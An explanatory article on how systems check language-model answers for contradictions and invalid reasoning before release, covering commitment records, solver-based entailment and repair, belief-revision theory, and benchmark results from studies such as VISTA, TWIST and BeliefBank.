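# Checking the consistency and logical validity of AI model outputs before they are shown

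## What is checked, by what, and when

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants and many other products, learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage one short piece at a time. A model can write fluently and still contradict something it wrote earlier, or draw a conclusion that does not follow from the information it has. Researchers and companies have therefore built checks that run after the model drafts an answer and before a reader sees it. Some keep a record of the model's earlier statements and compare each new answer with it. Others test the reasoning that leads to the answer.

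### An example

Suppose a user tells a model that a museum admits members and visitors under 18 free and charges everyone else €12. The user adds that Dana is 16 and goes most weekends, that Dana's uncle Omar is 40, and that they want to go together. The user asks what Omar will pay, and the model answers €12. The user then asks whether Dana gets in free, and the model says yes, reasoning that members enter free and Dana goes most weekends. Finally, the user asks what the two will pay in total, and the model answers €0.

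The last answer is inconsistent with the one about Omar. The fault in the answer about Dana is easier to miss because its conclusion is correct. Dana is under 18 and so enters free. But the model's reason does not support that conclusion, since a person can go to a museum every weekend without being a member.

Each of the model's answers is a *commitment*, a statement the user can hold the model to later in the same conversation or task. The rules and the facts about Dana and Omar are the premises. The premises and commitments together form the *belief state*, which should be free of contradiction. (The term refers to a list of statements and implies nothing about whether models have beliefs.) A set of statements is *satisfiable* when all of them can be true together. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) defines a contradiction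 as occurring when a new commitment makes a satisfiable belief state unsatisfiable. After the answers about Omar and about Dana, the museum belief state is still satisfiable, because Omar may have no membership and pay €12. Once the model adds that the visit costs nothing, there is no possible Saturday on which all its answers are true.

The premises alone do not rule out a free visit, since Omar might be a member. A checker that compared each answer only with the museum's rules would pass both "€12" and "nothing". Detecting the contradiction requires comparing each answer with a record of the model's earlier answers.

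Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if they are true. To test this, a checker adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and determines whether they can all be true together. If they cannot, they are unsatisfiable, and the premises entail the conclusion. In symbols, P ⊨ C exactly when P ∧ ¬C is unsatisfiable. "Dana pays" cannot be true alongside Dana's age and the rule for under-18s, so the premises entail that Dana enters free. "Omar pays" and "Omar does not pay" are each consistent with the premises, so neither is entailed. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks a model's reasoning step by step, uses this test to sort each new statement as entailed, contradicted, or consistent but not entailed. "Omar pays €12" belongs to the third category, so the model should have answered that the price depends on membership.

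A reasoning step is *valid* when its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. The model's step about Dana is invalid. Adding the premise that everyone who goes most weekends is a member would make it valid, but someone would then have to find out, by means other than logic, whether that premise is true.

Consistency is therefore a weaker property than truth. If the model had answered the last question with "€12 in total", all its answers would have agreed with one another and with the premises, but two of them would still be false if Omar has a membership card in his wallet. A correct answer is also weak evidence of valid reasoning. The same bad step could easily give a wrong price for a 30-year-old who goes most weekends. Feng and colleagues point out that models often make logical errors in their *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning a model writes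 before its answer, even when the final answer is correct.

Contradictions also undermine later checks. In classical logic, an inconsistent set of statements entails every statement, and Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, builds this into the formal model of a belief state. If both "Omar pays €12" and "the visit costs nothing" stay in the record, a checker that tests new answers only for entailment will approve anything, including that Dana is 70, so it has to test for satisfiability as well.

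### From draft to released answer

Most checking systems follow roughly the same steps. The model generates a draft, and an extraction step picks out the claims that matter, either as plain sentences or as logical formulas. Translating ordinary language into a formal language that a program can read is called *formalization*, or *autoformalization* when a model does it. A *verifier*, meaning whatever accepts or rejects an output, then checks the claims. Depending on the result, the system releases the answer, returns it to the model for revision, abstains, or passes the case to a person.

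In the museum conversation, extraction would turn "it won't cost you anything" into the claim that Dana's price and Omar's price add up to zero. The verifier would report that this conflicts with Omar's €12. A good revision would replace both figures with a question about whether Omar is a member.

The verifier checks only the extracted claims, not the draft, so it can miss mistakes made during extraction. If the extraction step leaves Omar out of the sum, the verifier checks only that Dana pays nothing, and approves. It can also miss an invalid step when the system extracts a conclusion without the reasons for it. "Dana enters free" follows from the museum's rules, so a verifier that has all the rules will accept it even if the model reached it through an invalid step. To catch that step, the verifier has to test the conclusion against the reasons the model gave.

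The timing of the check also matters. Feng and colleagues check each step of a chain of thought in turn. Salla and colleagues check after each answer in a sequence of questions or, when all the questions are available at the start, once at the end. An early check keeps later answers from building on a bad commitment. A check at the end lets the system consider every answer before changing any, but in a live conversation the user has already read the earlier answers, so the system can only correct them openly.

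### What each verifier asks a user to trust

A *solver*, such as the widely used Z3, is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas is satisfiable. A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step obeys the rules of the logic. Users of either program have to trust that it has no relevant bugs and that the formulas mean the same as the original sentences. The translation is often the weaker point, because a language model usually does it. In Feng and colleagues' system, Z3 checks whether conclusions follow from premises, but a language model writes the formulas and supplies premises that the reasoning left unstated. Z3 would accept an argument that needed a false premise, such as their example "the sky is purple", if the conclusion followed from it. They therefore add a language model that judges whether the premises are acceptable.

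A separate model can also act as the whole verifier. It can be an *LLM judge*, which is a language model prompted to assess an output, or a model trained specially for grading. Such a verifier reads ordinary prose, so it needs no formalization, and it can assess matters that are hard to put into formulas, such as whether a document supports a claim. But the user has to trust its judgement in each case, and trust that its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. If both models tend to treat regular visitors as members, the judge will approve the step about Dana, and its approval will not be evidence that the step is valid.

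*Self-verification*, in which a model assesses its own output, takes the fewest resources. The user has to trust the model to detect an error it has just made, and Feng and colleagues hold that language models "cannot reliably verify their own logic".

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer as follows.

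| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The five wrong answers that the verifier accepts are *false approvals*, which statisticians call false positives. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 60 out of 65, or about 92%. *Recall* is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Readers who see only accepted answers get correct ones about 92% of the time instead of 80%, but they miss 20 correct answers. Both figures are needed, because a verifier that accepted only one correct answer and rejected the other 99 answers would have a precision of 100% and a recall of just over 1%.

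The same five false approvals make up 5% of all decisions, about 8% of the accepted answers and 25% of the wrong answers. A developer could truthfully publish any of these as an error rate, so a reader needs to know which total the developer divided by.

Precision also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the model gets only 20 out of 100 harder questions right, while the verifier still accepts three quarters of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 15 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 43%.

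All these figures depend on what researchers count as correct. Rejecting the model's answer about Dana is a mistake that lowers the verifier's recall if they score final answers, but it is the right decision if they score reasoning.

### Older work on commitments and contradictions

A verifier that reports a contradiction does not determine which statement to drop. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem, and on how to record what has been said, long before language models existed. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a "formal dialectic", the study of dialogues that run by fixed rules. According to course notes from McMaster University, some of these rules determine what a speaker may say given what has gone before, while others govern "commitment-stores", which track each speaker's commitments at each turn. Hamblin's dialectical standard requires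 only that the premises of an argument be accepted, not that they be true, so a commitment-store can contain falsehoods. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses commitment stores in debates between people and language models. A claim adds a proposition to the speaker's store, a concession adds the opponent's claim, and a retraction removes a proposition. A language model updates the stores and decides when two differently worded statements amount to the same commitment, so the record depends on how the model interprets them.

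Truth maintenance systems also record the reasons for each belief. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, described a program that keeps a belief only while at least one of its recorded justifications holds. A justification can depend on something not having been proved. The model's €12 for Omar, for instance, could rest on the assumption that he is not a member, which stands until something proves that he is. When a contradiction appears, the program traces the justifications back to the assumptions that contributed to it. It stores the finding that these assumptions cannot all hold, which Doyle calls a "nogood", and retracts one of them. The stored nogood prevents the program from falling into the same contradiction again. The program can still make mistakes if the recorded justifications are wrong or incomplete. If the record gives Dana's weekend visits as the sole reason for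 free entry, and Dana stops going every weekend, the program will drop a belief that is still true.

In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) formalized the question of what to retract. Their theory is now called AGM, after their initials. Gärdenfors illustrates the problem with a database of four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one statement has to be retracted, but logic does not determine which. AGM's guiding principle is *minimal change*, or keeping as much of the old set as possible. To give up a statement, one finds the largest subsets of the old set that do not imply it, selects one or more, and keeps the statements common to all those selected. The selection needs information from outside logic, such as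 a ranking of beliefs by how firmly they are entrenched. When a new statement conflicts with the old set, AGM requires keeping the new statement and retracting old ones.

Salla and colleagues use the principle of minimal change to repair a model's answers, but they reverse this priority, so their system tries to change the newest answer before earlier ones. That is sensible when the newest statement is another answer from the same model and not a fresh observation of a black swan. But the principle gives less guidance than it seems to. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott considers belief sets that, like AGM's, include all their own logical consequences. He proves that when a new statement contradicts such a set, the changes made by one possible revision are never a proper subset of the changes made by another, so by that measure every revision is minimal. Counting changes to a finite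 list of commitments avoids this result but can still produce ties. In the museum conversation, withdrawing "Omar pays €12" and withdrawing "the visit costs nothing" each change one commitment, and which of the two was wrong depends on whether Omar is a member.

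## Keeping a list of what has been said in a conversation

A checker can be given the whole conversation, or a running list of the model's statements, each extracted as the model makes it. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker of the same name that keeps such a list, and measures how much the list helps.

### How VISTA builds its list

VISTA is designed for conversations in which each assistant turn draws on a reference text, such as an encyclopedia article. A language model carries out every stage, with a different prompt for each.

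The model first splits the assistant's new turn into short claims that make sense on their own. It uses the earlier conversation to replace words like "he" or "there" with names. It also extracts the assumptions behind a sentence. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields two claims, that embroidery is a needlework technique and that the assistant didn't know this.

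The model then compares each claim with the reference text and the list of claims from earlier turns. It marks a claim as verified only if the text or the list directly supports it, and sorts the rest into four groups. A claim is *contradicted* if either one refutes it, and it *lacks evidence* if it might be true but neither supports it. Opinions and personal experiences are *out of scope*, and statements such as "I don't know" are *abstentions*.

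Finally, VISTA adds the verified and out-of-scope claims to the list and discards the others. It keeps opinions because a speaker can contradict those too. In one test conversation, the assistant mentions that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll, then repeats this several turns later, when the reference text is an article about Michael Jackson. VISTA can verify the repeated claim only because it is on the list.

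This list is narrower than Hamblin's commitment store, which also holds unsupported statements. In the museum conversation, suppose the reference text contains the museum's prices and the facts about Dana and Omar. A strict verifier would mark "Omar pays €12" as unsupported, since Omar might be a member, and VISTA would leave the claim off the list. When a later output states that the visit costs nothing, VISTA could mark this as unsupported too, but the list would not contain the €12 claim that the new statement contradicts.

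The model's mistakes also affect the list. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims by hand, and VISTA gave the same label to 82% of them when running on GPT-5 and 65% when running on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. A wrong label can keep a real commitment off the list or add an unsupported claim, which VISTA will then treat as evidence for later claims.

### Testing the list on contradictory dialogues

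On FaithDial, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia, VISTA correctly decided whether a turn was fully supported in 81.7% of cases, with or without the list. Most of these turns depend only on the reference text, and contradictions are rare in such data. The students found only eight among their 888 claims, although the researchers had deliberately included some conversations in which they expected contradictions.

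Lewis and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 500 dialogues from the RGM-Contradictions dataset. In half of them, a turn written by a model contradicts an earlier turn by the same speaker. The dialogues have no reference texts, so a checker has to rely on what the speakers have said.

The table below gives each checker's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged dialogues that contain a contradiction) and recall (the share of contradictory dialogues that the checker flags). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. "List only" is VISTA's standard form, which uses the conversation to extract claims but not to verify or sort them.

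| Model | List only | Conversation only | List and conversation | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 76.2 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 50.0 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 19.1 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Adding the full conversation to the standard form raised F1 for every model, by 9.3 points for GPT-4o to 61.2 points for GPT-5. GPT-5's recall rose from 15% to 86%. Lewis and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a speaker who says at one point that their brother lives out of town and at another that their brother lives in the city. As two items on a list, these claims are compatible, because the speaker might have two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one.

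The results are less clear when VISTA is compared with an LLM judge, which reads the conversation and gives a verdict without extracting claims. VISTA, given both the list and the conversation, was more accurate than the judge for four of the five models but had a higher F1 for only three. The two measures gave different results for Llama-3.1-8B. As a judge, this model flagged 236 of the 250 contradictory dialogues, but also 219 of the 250 consistent ones. A checker that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7, almost the same as this judge's 67.0. With GPT-5, the judge did better on both measures. VISTA's prompts also contain worked examples, which the judge's prompt lacks, so the list may not account for all of VISTA's advantage with the other models.

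A fairer test of the list is to remove it and leave everything else in place. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 23.6 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 22.7, but GPT-5's by only 1.0. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a list of short claims helps weaker models find the relevant earlier statement in a long exchange, while stronger models can find it without the list. This is plausible, but the results fit it only loosely. Qwen3-32B's score fell less than GPT-4o's, and DeepSeek-V3 is hardly a weak model by VISTA's own measure, since it labelled the students' claims more accurately than GPT-4o did.

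For all five models, the conversation without the list gave better results than the list without the conversation, so a developer who can keep only one is better off keeping the conversation. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about memory systems, which store facts and summaries from past conversations so that a model can answer questions about them later. The paper compared six such systems with a plain search of the original conversation. On one benchmark, the best search setup answered 78% of questions correctly and the best memory system 64%. On another, the scores were 56% and 54%. Some of the systems had lost the necessary information while building their memories. When the model was given the entire history instead, it scored below 25%, so a checker for very long conversations also needs a good way to find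 the relevant passages.

Even the better checkers in the table would raise many false alarms in everyday use. Given both the list and the conversation, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 36 of the 250 consistent dialogues, or about 14%. Half of the test dialogues contained a contradiction. If only one in a hundred did, about 6% of the dialogues GPT-5 flagged would actually contain one. VISTA is also slow for a live conversation, taking between ten seconds and three minutes to check one FaithDial dialogue. Lewis and colleagues designed it for evaluating models, where delays matter less.

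### Adding and withdrawing commitments

VISTA has no rule for removing a claim from its list. Suppose "Omar pays €12" is on the list and the model then says, "Sorry, the price went up to €15." Unless the reference text supports the new price, VISTA would label the correction a contradicted claim because it conflicts with the list, and would keep the old price as evidence. AGM would keep the newer statement instead.

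Robinson and colleagues' debate system lets speakers withdraw commitments. A language model assigns each sentence to one of six types of move, taken from Henry Prakken's formal theory of persuasion. Four of these types change the speaker's commitment store. The examples here come from an imagined debate about museum prices.

| Move | Example | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Museums should be free." | Adds the statement if it is not there already |
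| Since | "They should, since children learn a lot there." | Adds the supporting reason if it is not there already |
| Concede | "I accept that guards cost money." | Adds the opponent's statement |
| Retract | "I no longer think they should be free." | Removes the statement |

Speakers use the remaining moves, "why" and "question", to ask for a reason or for information. Neither move changes the store. A debater who retracts their own opening claim, or concedes the opponent's, loses the debate.

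The rules are precise, but a language model decides when each one applies. Robinson and colleagues tested three models on 60 sentences and found an average F1 of about 0.6 across the six moves. Many of the errors were confusions between "why" and "question", which do not make the store inaccurate. Without those two moves, GPT-4o scored about 0.75. The remaining errors can be serious, because if the model mistakes a retraction for a new claim, the old commitment stays in the store.

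Before adding a statement, the system asks the model whether the store already contains it or something "semantically similar". This standard is loose, because similar statements can make different promises. If a museum says "members enter free", a member can enter free on a Tuesday, but not if it says "members enter free on Sundays". If the model treats one as a repeat of the other, the store will contain the wrong promise. This step checks only for repeats, so a speaker's store can come to contain both a statement and its negation.

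A language model that takes part in a debate also judges whether it has conceded or retracted its opening claim, and therefore whether it has lost. Robinson and colleagues warn that some models may admit defeat more readily than others. Any assistant that kept its own list of commitments would have the same weakness, since it could abandon a position without recording the change.

### Contradiction or change of mind

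People often change their minds without saying so. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026), a proposed benchmark for systems that remember conversations, gives the example of a speaker named Caroline, who rules out ever moving back to Europe in the fourth of a series of conversations but mentions in the seventeenth having started to apply for jobs in Stockholm. A good system should detect the conflict without being asked and point to both statements.

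The two statements can both be true, because a person can apply for a job in Stockholm and never move there. They conflict only if we add the premise that people apply for jobs in places where they are willing to live. A solver given only the two statements would find no contradiction. The task in TWIST is therefore to find unexplained changes of position, a broader category than logical contradiction.

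A system could do well on this example by flagging every mention of Sweden. To prevent that, TWIST pairs the example with a harmless remark on the same subject, "I miss Sweden sometimes, especially in winter." Other harmless cases include a speaker who openly admits to changing their mind, and two facts that only seem to conflict, such as having both painting and pottery as hobbies. A system that flags these loses points.

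TWIST has four parts, and only one has results so far. The part with the Stockholm example is still a specification. The completed part tests whether a system can tell if a draft message contradicts what the recipient said earlier, which is close to checking an answer before release. Of its 161 drafts, 38 contradict the record, 61 are plainly consistent, and 62 look contradictory but are not.

Panda gave three models the whole conversation along with each draft. Claude caught 95% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged 8% of the drafts that only looked contradictory. Gemini's figures were 92% and 10%. GPT-4o caught as many contradictions as Claude but wrongly flagged 63% of such drafts. When Panda gave the models only passages retrieved by a search, Claude's false flags rose to 26% and Gemini's to 16%. A commercial product from MindTwin, Panda's company, wrongly flagged only 2% but missed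 more than half of the contradictions.

In another condition, Panda gave the models only the passages most relevant to each draft. All three then caught every contradiction, but Claude wrongly flagged half of the lookalikes. Two sentences can seem to contradict each other when the explanation is elsewhere in the conversation, which is another reason not to rely on a list of extracted claims alone. The numbers are rough because the sample had only 38 contradictions. GPT-4o also flagged 71% of the contradictory drafts without seeing any conversation, so the wording of the drafts reveals some of the answers.

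Dates can help a system tell an update from a contradiction. *MemoryLACE* (2026) describes a memory system with a separate rule for each. If a new statement reports a later state of the same thing, such as a new job, the system marks the old statement as inactive but keeps it as history. If two statements about the same time and subject cannot both be true, the system keeps both active and links them, so that the model answering a question has access to both and to the conflict between them. In the museum example, a price rise would make the €12 price inactive, while two different prices for the same day would both stay active. A language model still has to decide which rule applies.

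### Long conversations and shifted qualifiers

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models deal with contradictions in very long conversations. Its benchmark, BEAM, contains 100 artificial conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). One of the benchmark's ten tasks asks models to detect and reconcile conflicting statements that lie far apart. A language model grades the answers against a list of points that a good answer should contain. No model scored above 5.3 out of 100 on this task at any length, which made it the hardest of the ten. The four models tested, which included GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were small or are now old.

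Later systems have done better on the shortest conversations. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) reports scores between 10.5 and 32.3 for six memory systems running on GPT-4.1-mini, and 36.7 for the best of them on the larger GPT-4.1. *MemoryLACE* reports 40.3 with the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Without information about dates, its score fell to 26.6 because it more easily mistook updates for contradictions. These scores rest on only 40 questions, and some of the improvement may come from differences in grading. Zhou and colleagues found that BEAM's published grading prompt left out the question the model was answering, and had to restore it. Even the best of these systems earns less than half of the available points.

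Some contradictions are hard to detect even in a short conversation. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of pairs of conversations, where one conversation in each pair has a single planted fault. To get credit, a judge must choose the better conversation, find the faulty turn and name the type of fault. In one type, the assistant contradicts itself by shifting a qualifier, so that "the primary factor" later becomes "one of several factors". As with Caroline's plans, both statements can be true, since the most important of several factors is also one of them. But the second would mislead a reader who relied on the first. In the matching good conversation, the assistant either keeps its qualifiers or says openly what has changed.

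The final benchmark includes 88 pairs with this fault. The four strongest judges, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually identified it correctly, but the four weakest often labelled it as evasion, meaning the assistant had avoided the question. That mistake would matter in a system that revises answers, because an assistant told to be more direct may repeat the contradiction more confidently.

The ranking also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the original set and came second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Both models did better at finding faults in conversations they had written themselves. But they had been told to plant those faults, and a model may be much worse at noticing a contradiction it did not intend.

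## Keeping the answers to many questions jointly consistent

A record of a model's answers can reveal a conflict, but resolving it requires choosing which answer to change. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used a solver to make this choice in *BeliefBank*. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, more than 12,000 yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence. They also collected 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The solver then searched for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty for overturned answers and broken rules, which is a weighted MaxSAT problem. For example, Macaw had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would also have conflicted with its answer that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

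The solver raised the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from 72.5% to 96%, and the F1 score for accuracy from 69 to 86. It also made new mistakes. For example, Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules about cats together outweighed a strong one, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat".

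Kassner and colleagues had to gather their rules in advance. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced the rules with a second model that estimates whether one answer entails or contradicts another. On questions from the BeliefBank dataset, their system, ConCoRD, raised the F1 of one version of Macaw from 83 to 91 and its consistency from 84% to 92%. Using the BeliefBank rules instead gave slightly higher consistency (93%) but a lower F1 (86).

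ConCoRD's second model compares answers in pairs, so it can miss conflicts that involve three or more answers. For example, any two of the statements "Ben or Chloe is on duty", "Ben is off duty" and "Chloe is off duty" can be true together, but all three cannot. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that arbitrarily large sets of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair is consistent. A checker has to test the whole set to find such conflicts, as Salla and colleagues do.

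### From answers to a belief state

Salla and colleagues give a model a "case file", which is a set of premises, and a bundle of related questions. Each question asks about one statement, and the model labels it "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". "Entailed" commits the model to the statement and "contradicted" commits it to the negation. "Unknown" adds no commitment. After *t* questions, the belief state is

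B*ₜ* = φ(P) ∧ ψ(q₁, a₁) ∧ … ∧ ψ(q*ₜ*, a*ₜ*)

Here φ(P) is the translation of the premises into logic, ψ(q₁, a₁) is the commitment that comes from giving answer a₁ to question q₁, and ∧ means "and". The system handles each question in four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and a further prompt asks it to extract the commitment.
2. A solver tests whether the belief state, including the new commitment, is satisfiable. If it is, the system accepts the answer.
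3. If it is not, the solver returns an *unsat core*, a group of commitments that cannot all be true given the premises.
4. The model receives the core and proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if the solver finds the new belief state satisfiable.

A repair can change the label of the current answer, keep the label but weaken the commitment, or retract earlier commitments that appear in the core. The system chooses the working repair that retracts the fewest earlier commitments. It breaks ties first by keeping the current label, then by choosing the simplest commitment. If two attempts fail, it drops the new commitment and changes the label to "unknown".

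If the premises are satisfiable, correct labels cannot cause a conflict, because they add only what the premises already entail. An unsatisfiable belief state therefore proves that at least one answer, or its translation into logic, is wrong.

### Three answers that clash

Suppose a museum needs at least one of its three guards, Ana, Ben and Chloe, on duty every Saturday, and Ana works only on weekdays. A user asks whether each guard is on duty this Saturday, and the model answers "contradicted" for all three. That is correct for Ana, but the answers for Ben and Chloe should be "unknown", because the premises do not settle whether Ben, Chloe or both will be there.

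With *a*, *b* and *c* standing for "Ana is on duty", "Ben is on duty" and "Chloe is on duty", and ¬ for "not", the belief state develops like this:

| Statement | Model's label | Commitment | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is on duty | Contradicted | ¬*a* | Satisfiable |
| Ben is on duty | Contradicted | ¬*b* | Satisfiable, but only if Chloe is on duty |
| Chloe is on duty | Contradicted | ¬*c* | Unsatisfiable |

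One way to find the core is to remove the commitments one at a time. Without ¬*a*, the conflict remains, because the premises already rule Ana out, so ¬*a* can be left out. Without ¬*b*, the conflict disappears, because Ben could be on duty, so ¬*b* has to stay. The same is true of ¬*c*. The core is therefore ¬*b* and ¬*c*, and it is minimal, meaning that removing either member ends the conflict. Many solvers can return a core directly, though not always a minimal one.

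The system now compares repairs. Changing Chloe's label to "unknown" resolves the conflict without retracting anything earlier. Changing it to "entailed" would too, but that adds a commitment, so "unknown" is simpler. Retracting ¬*b* would also work, but it ranks lower because it gives up an earlier commitment. Weakening does not help here, since ¬*c* is already a single statement. It helps when the extraction step has recorded a statement that goes beyond the question, such as "neither Chloe nor the trainee is on duty".

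The user ends up with "no" for Ana, "no" for Ben and "unknown" for Chloe. These answers are consistent, but the one about Ben is still wrong. A manager who relied on it would conclude that Chloe must be coming in. If the user had asked about Chloe before Ben, the system would have corrected the answer about Ben and kept the mistake about Chloe.

### How much the core helps

When Salla and colleagues asked models to retry, 91% of the sets ended up consistent if the models were shown the core, compared with 88% if they weren't. Showing the core had a larger effect in a related task in *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026), where models translated puzzles on topics such as schedules and seating into logic programs for a solver. If the solver found no solution, the model could revise its program. One version of the system told the model only that there was no solution, while another also gave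 it a minimal core.

Fourteen of the 77 puzzles had no solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept revising until it had a false solution to 11 of them when given only the verdict, but to just one when given the core. One puzzle was to colour four points, each adjacent to all the others, with three colours so that no neighbours matched. The model weakened the rule about neighbours when given only the verdict, and returned a colouring that broke the original rule. When given the core, which consisted of that rule, it left the rule unchanged, and the system correctly reported that the puzzle had no solution.

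The core may not explain all of the improvement, because the prompt that contained it also included an instruction to leave the program unchanged if the puzzle was impossible, and the other prompt did not. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, produced no false solutions with either prompt.

He and colleagues search for minimal conflicts using a language model, instead of a solver, to judge whether groups of claims are consistent. The search narrows each conflict down to the claims that cause it. The system then removes a small set of claims that includes at least one from every conflict. On one dataset, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this kept 97% of the valid claims. Asking the same model directly for the largest consistent subset kept only 57%. On a second dataset, asking directly did slightly better, keeping 98% against 96%. All the planted conflicts in the first dataset were between two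 claims, so the large gain there came from locating conflicts precisely, not from finding conflicts that pairwise checks would miss.

### Accuracy, consistency and cost

Salla and colleagues built 390 case files. Of these, 120 concern relations between things, 100 concern times and capacities, 80 concern policies such as access rules, and 90 have information deliberately left out. They tested eight open-weight models, five of them with the full range of methods. The baselines were a direct answer, a chain of thought, and a majority vote over 20 chains of thought. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results and the five-model average for consistent sets.

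| Method | Correct answers | Consistent sets | Consistent sets, five-model average | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 52% | 1.00 |
| Chain of thought | 84% | 60% | 56% | 1.16 |
| Vote over 20 | 86% | 63% | 59% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 84% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 91% | 1.55 |

The rise from 56% to 94% in Salla and colleagues' abstract is for DeepSeek-R1, which had the best final score of the five models. Checking alone accounts for 32 of the 38 percentage points. Repair adds the other six and recovers some accuracy, because the model can look for a better answer where checking alone would fall back on "unknown". Voting gave slightly more correct answers than repair, but took almost twice as long and left more than a third of the sets inconsistent.

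In the direct baseline, the model answers each question without seeing its earlier answers. Salla and colleagues also describe a baseline that includes them, as a chat assistant would, but give no results for it. Some of the contradictions might disappear if the model were reminded of what it had already said. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests whether models accept premises in separate questions and then deny the conclusion. It reports that repeating the earlier premises in the final question and sampling answers to a question more than once cut GPT-4's failure rate from 18.7% to 9.1%. But reminders do not always help. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) added a running record of the user's constraints to the prompts of four models. Accuracy rose by about two points for one model, fell by two to three points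 for two others, and did not clearly change for the fourth.

Other systems repair contradictions in similar ways. *LogicVault* also uses Z3 and returns a minimal core to the model, and it cut contradictions between answers by 78% across six models. It handles changes in the world, such as a new rota, separately, whereas Salla and colleagues assume that the premises stay fixed. Instead of a solver, *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* uses a model that judges entailment between sentences, like the one in ConCoRD. Its repairs raised the share of consistent sets by an average of 6.6 percentage points across 17 models. The benchmarks differ, so these gains do not show which method is best.

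### Whether abstention explains the gain

A model that answered "unknown" to every question would always be consistent, because it would make no commitments. Salla and colleagues therefore report how often the models gave this answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so 18% of the time without the checker, 19% with checking alone and 18% with repair. Qwen2.5-72B did so 17%, 17% and 16% of the time. The researchers conclude that the gain in consistency does not come from abstention.

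These figures for checking alone are hard to reconcile with the method. In the same experiment, checking raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%. Without repair, the system can fix a set only by changing at least one answer to "unknown". A set has about five questions, so fixing 30 sets out of 100 means changing at least 30 of roughly 510 answers, or 6%. The share of "unknown" should therefore have risen to about 24%. The figures for repair are more plausible, because a repair can replace "entailed" with "contradicted" without changing the share of "unknown".

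If the fallback replaces every conflicting answer with "unknown", all the sets should end up consistent, yet on average 16% did not. Salla and colleagues do not explain the gap. They may have scored the sets with different commitments from those the system extracted, and solver timeouts might also account for some of the inconsistent sets.

More abstention would not necessarily be bad. In the museum example, "unknown" is the right answer for both Ben and Chloe. Salla and colleagues attribute part of the improvement on case files with missing information to "unknown" replacing overconfident answers. But "unknown" is wrong when the premises settle the question and the model has merely failed to work it out. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) tests for this by asking about both a statement and its negation. If a model answers "unknown"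 to "Chloe is on duty" but "entailed" to "Chloe is not on duty", at least one of the labels must be wrong. With two models, this method improved accuracy and reduced the number of "unknown" answers that came from the model's own uncertainty.

### The labels and the size of the test

Salla and colleagues write that solvers verified all the benchmark's labels, but in the same section they describe running solvers on a sample of only 50 case files. For the other 340, they relied on three annotators, whose agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The solvers agreed with the annotators on all 50 files. That is encouraging, but a sample of this size could contain no errors even if about 5% of all the files had one.

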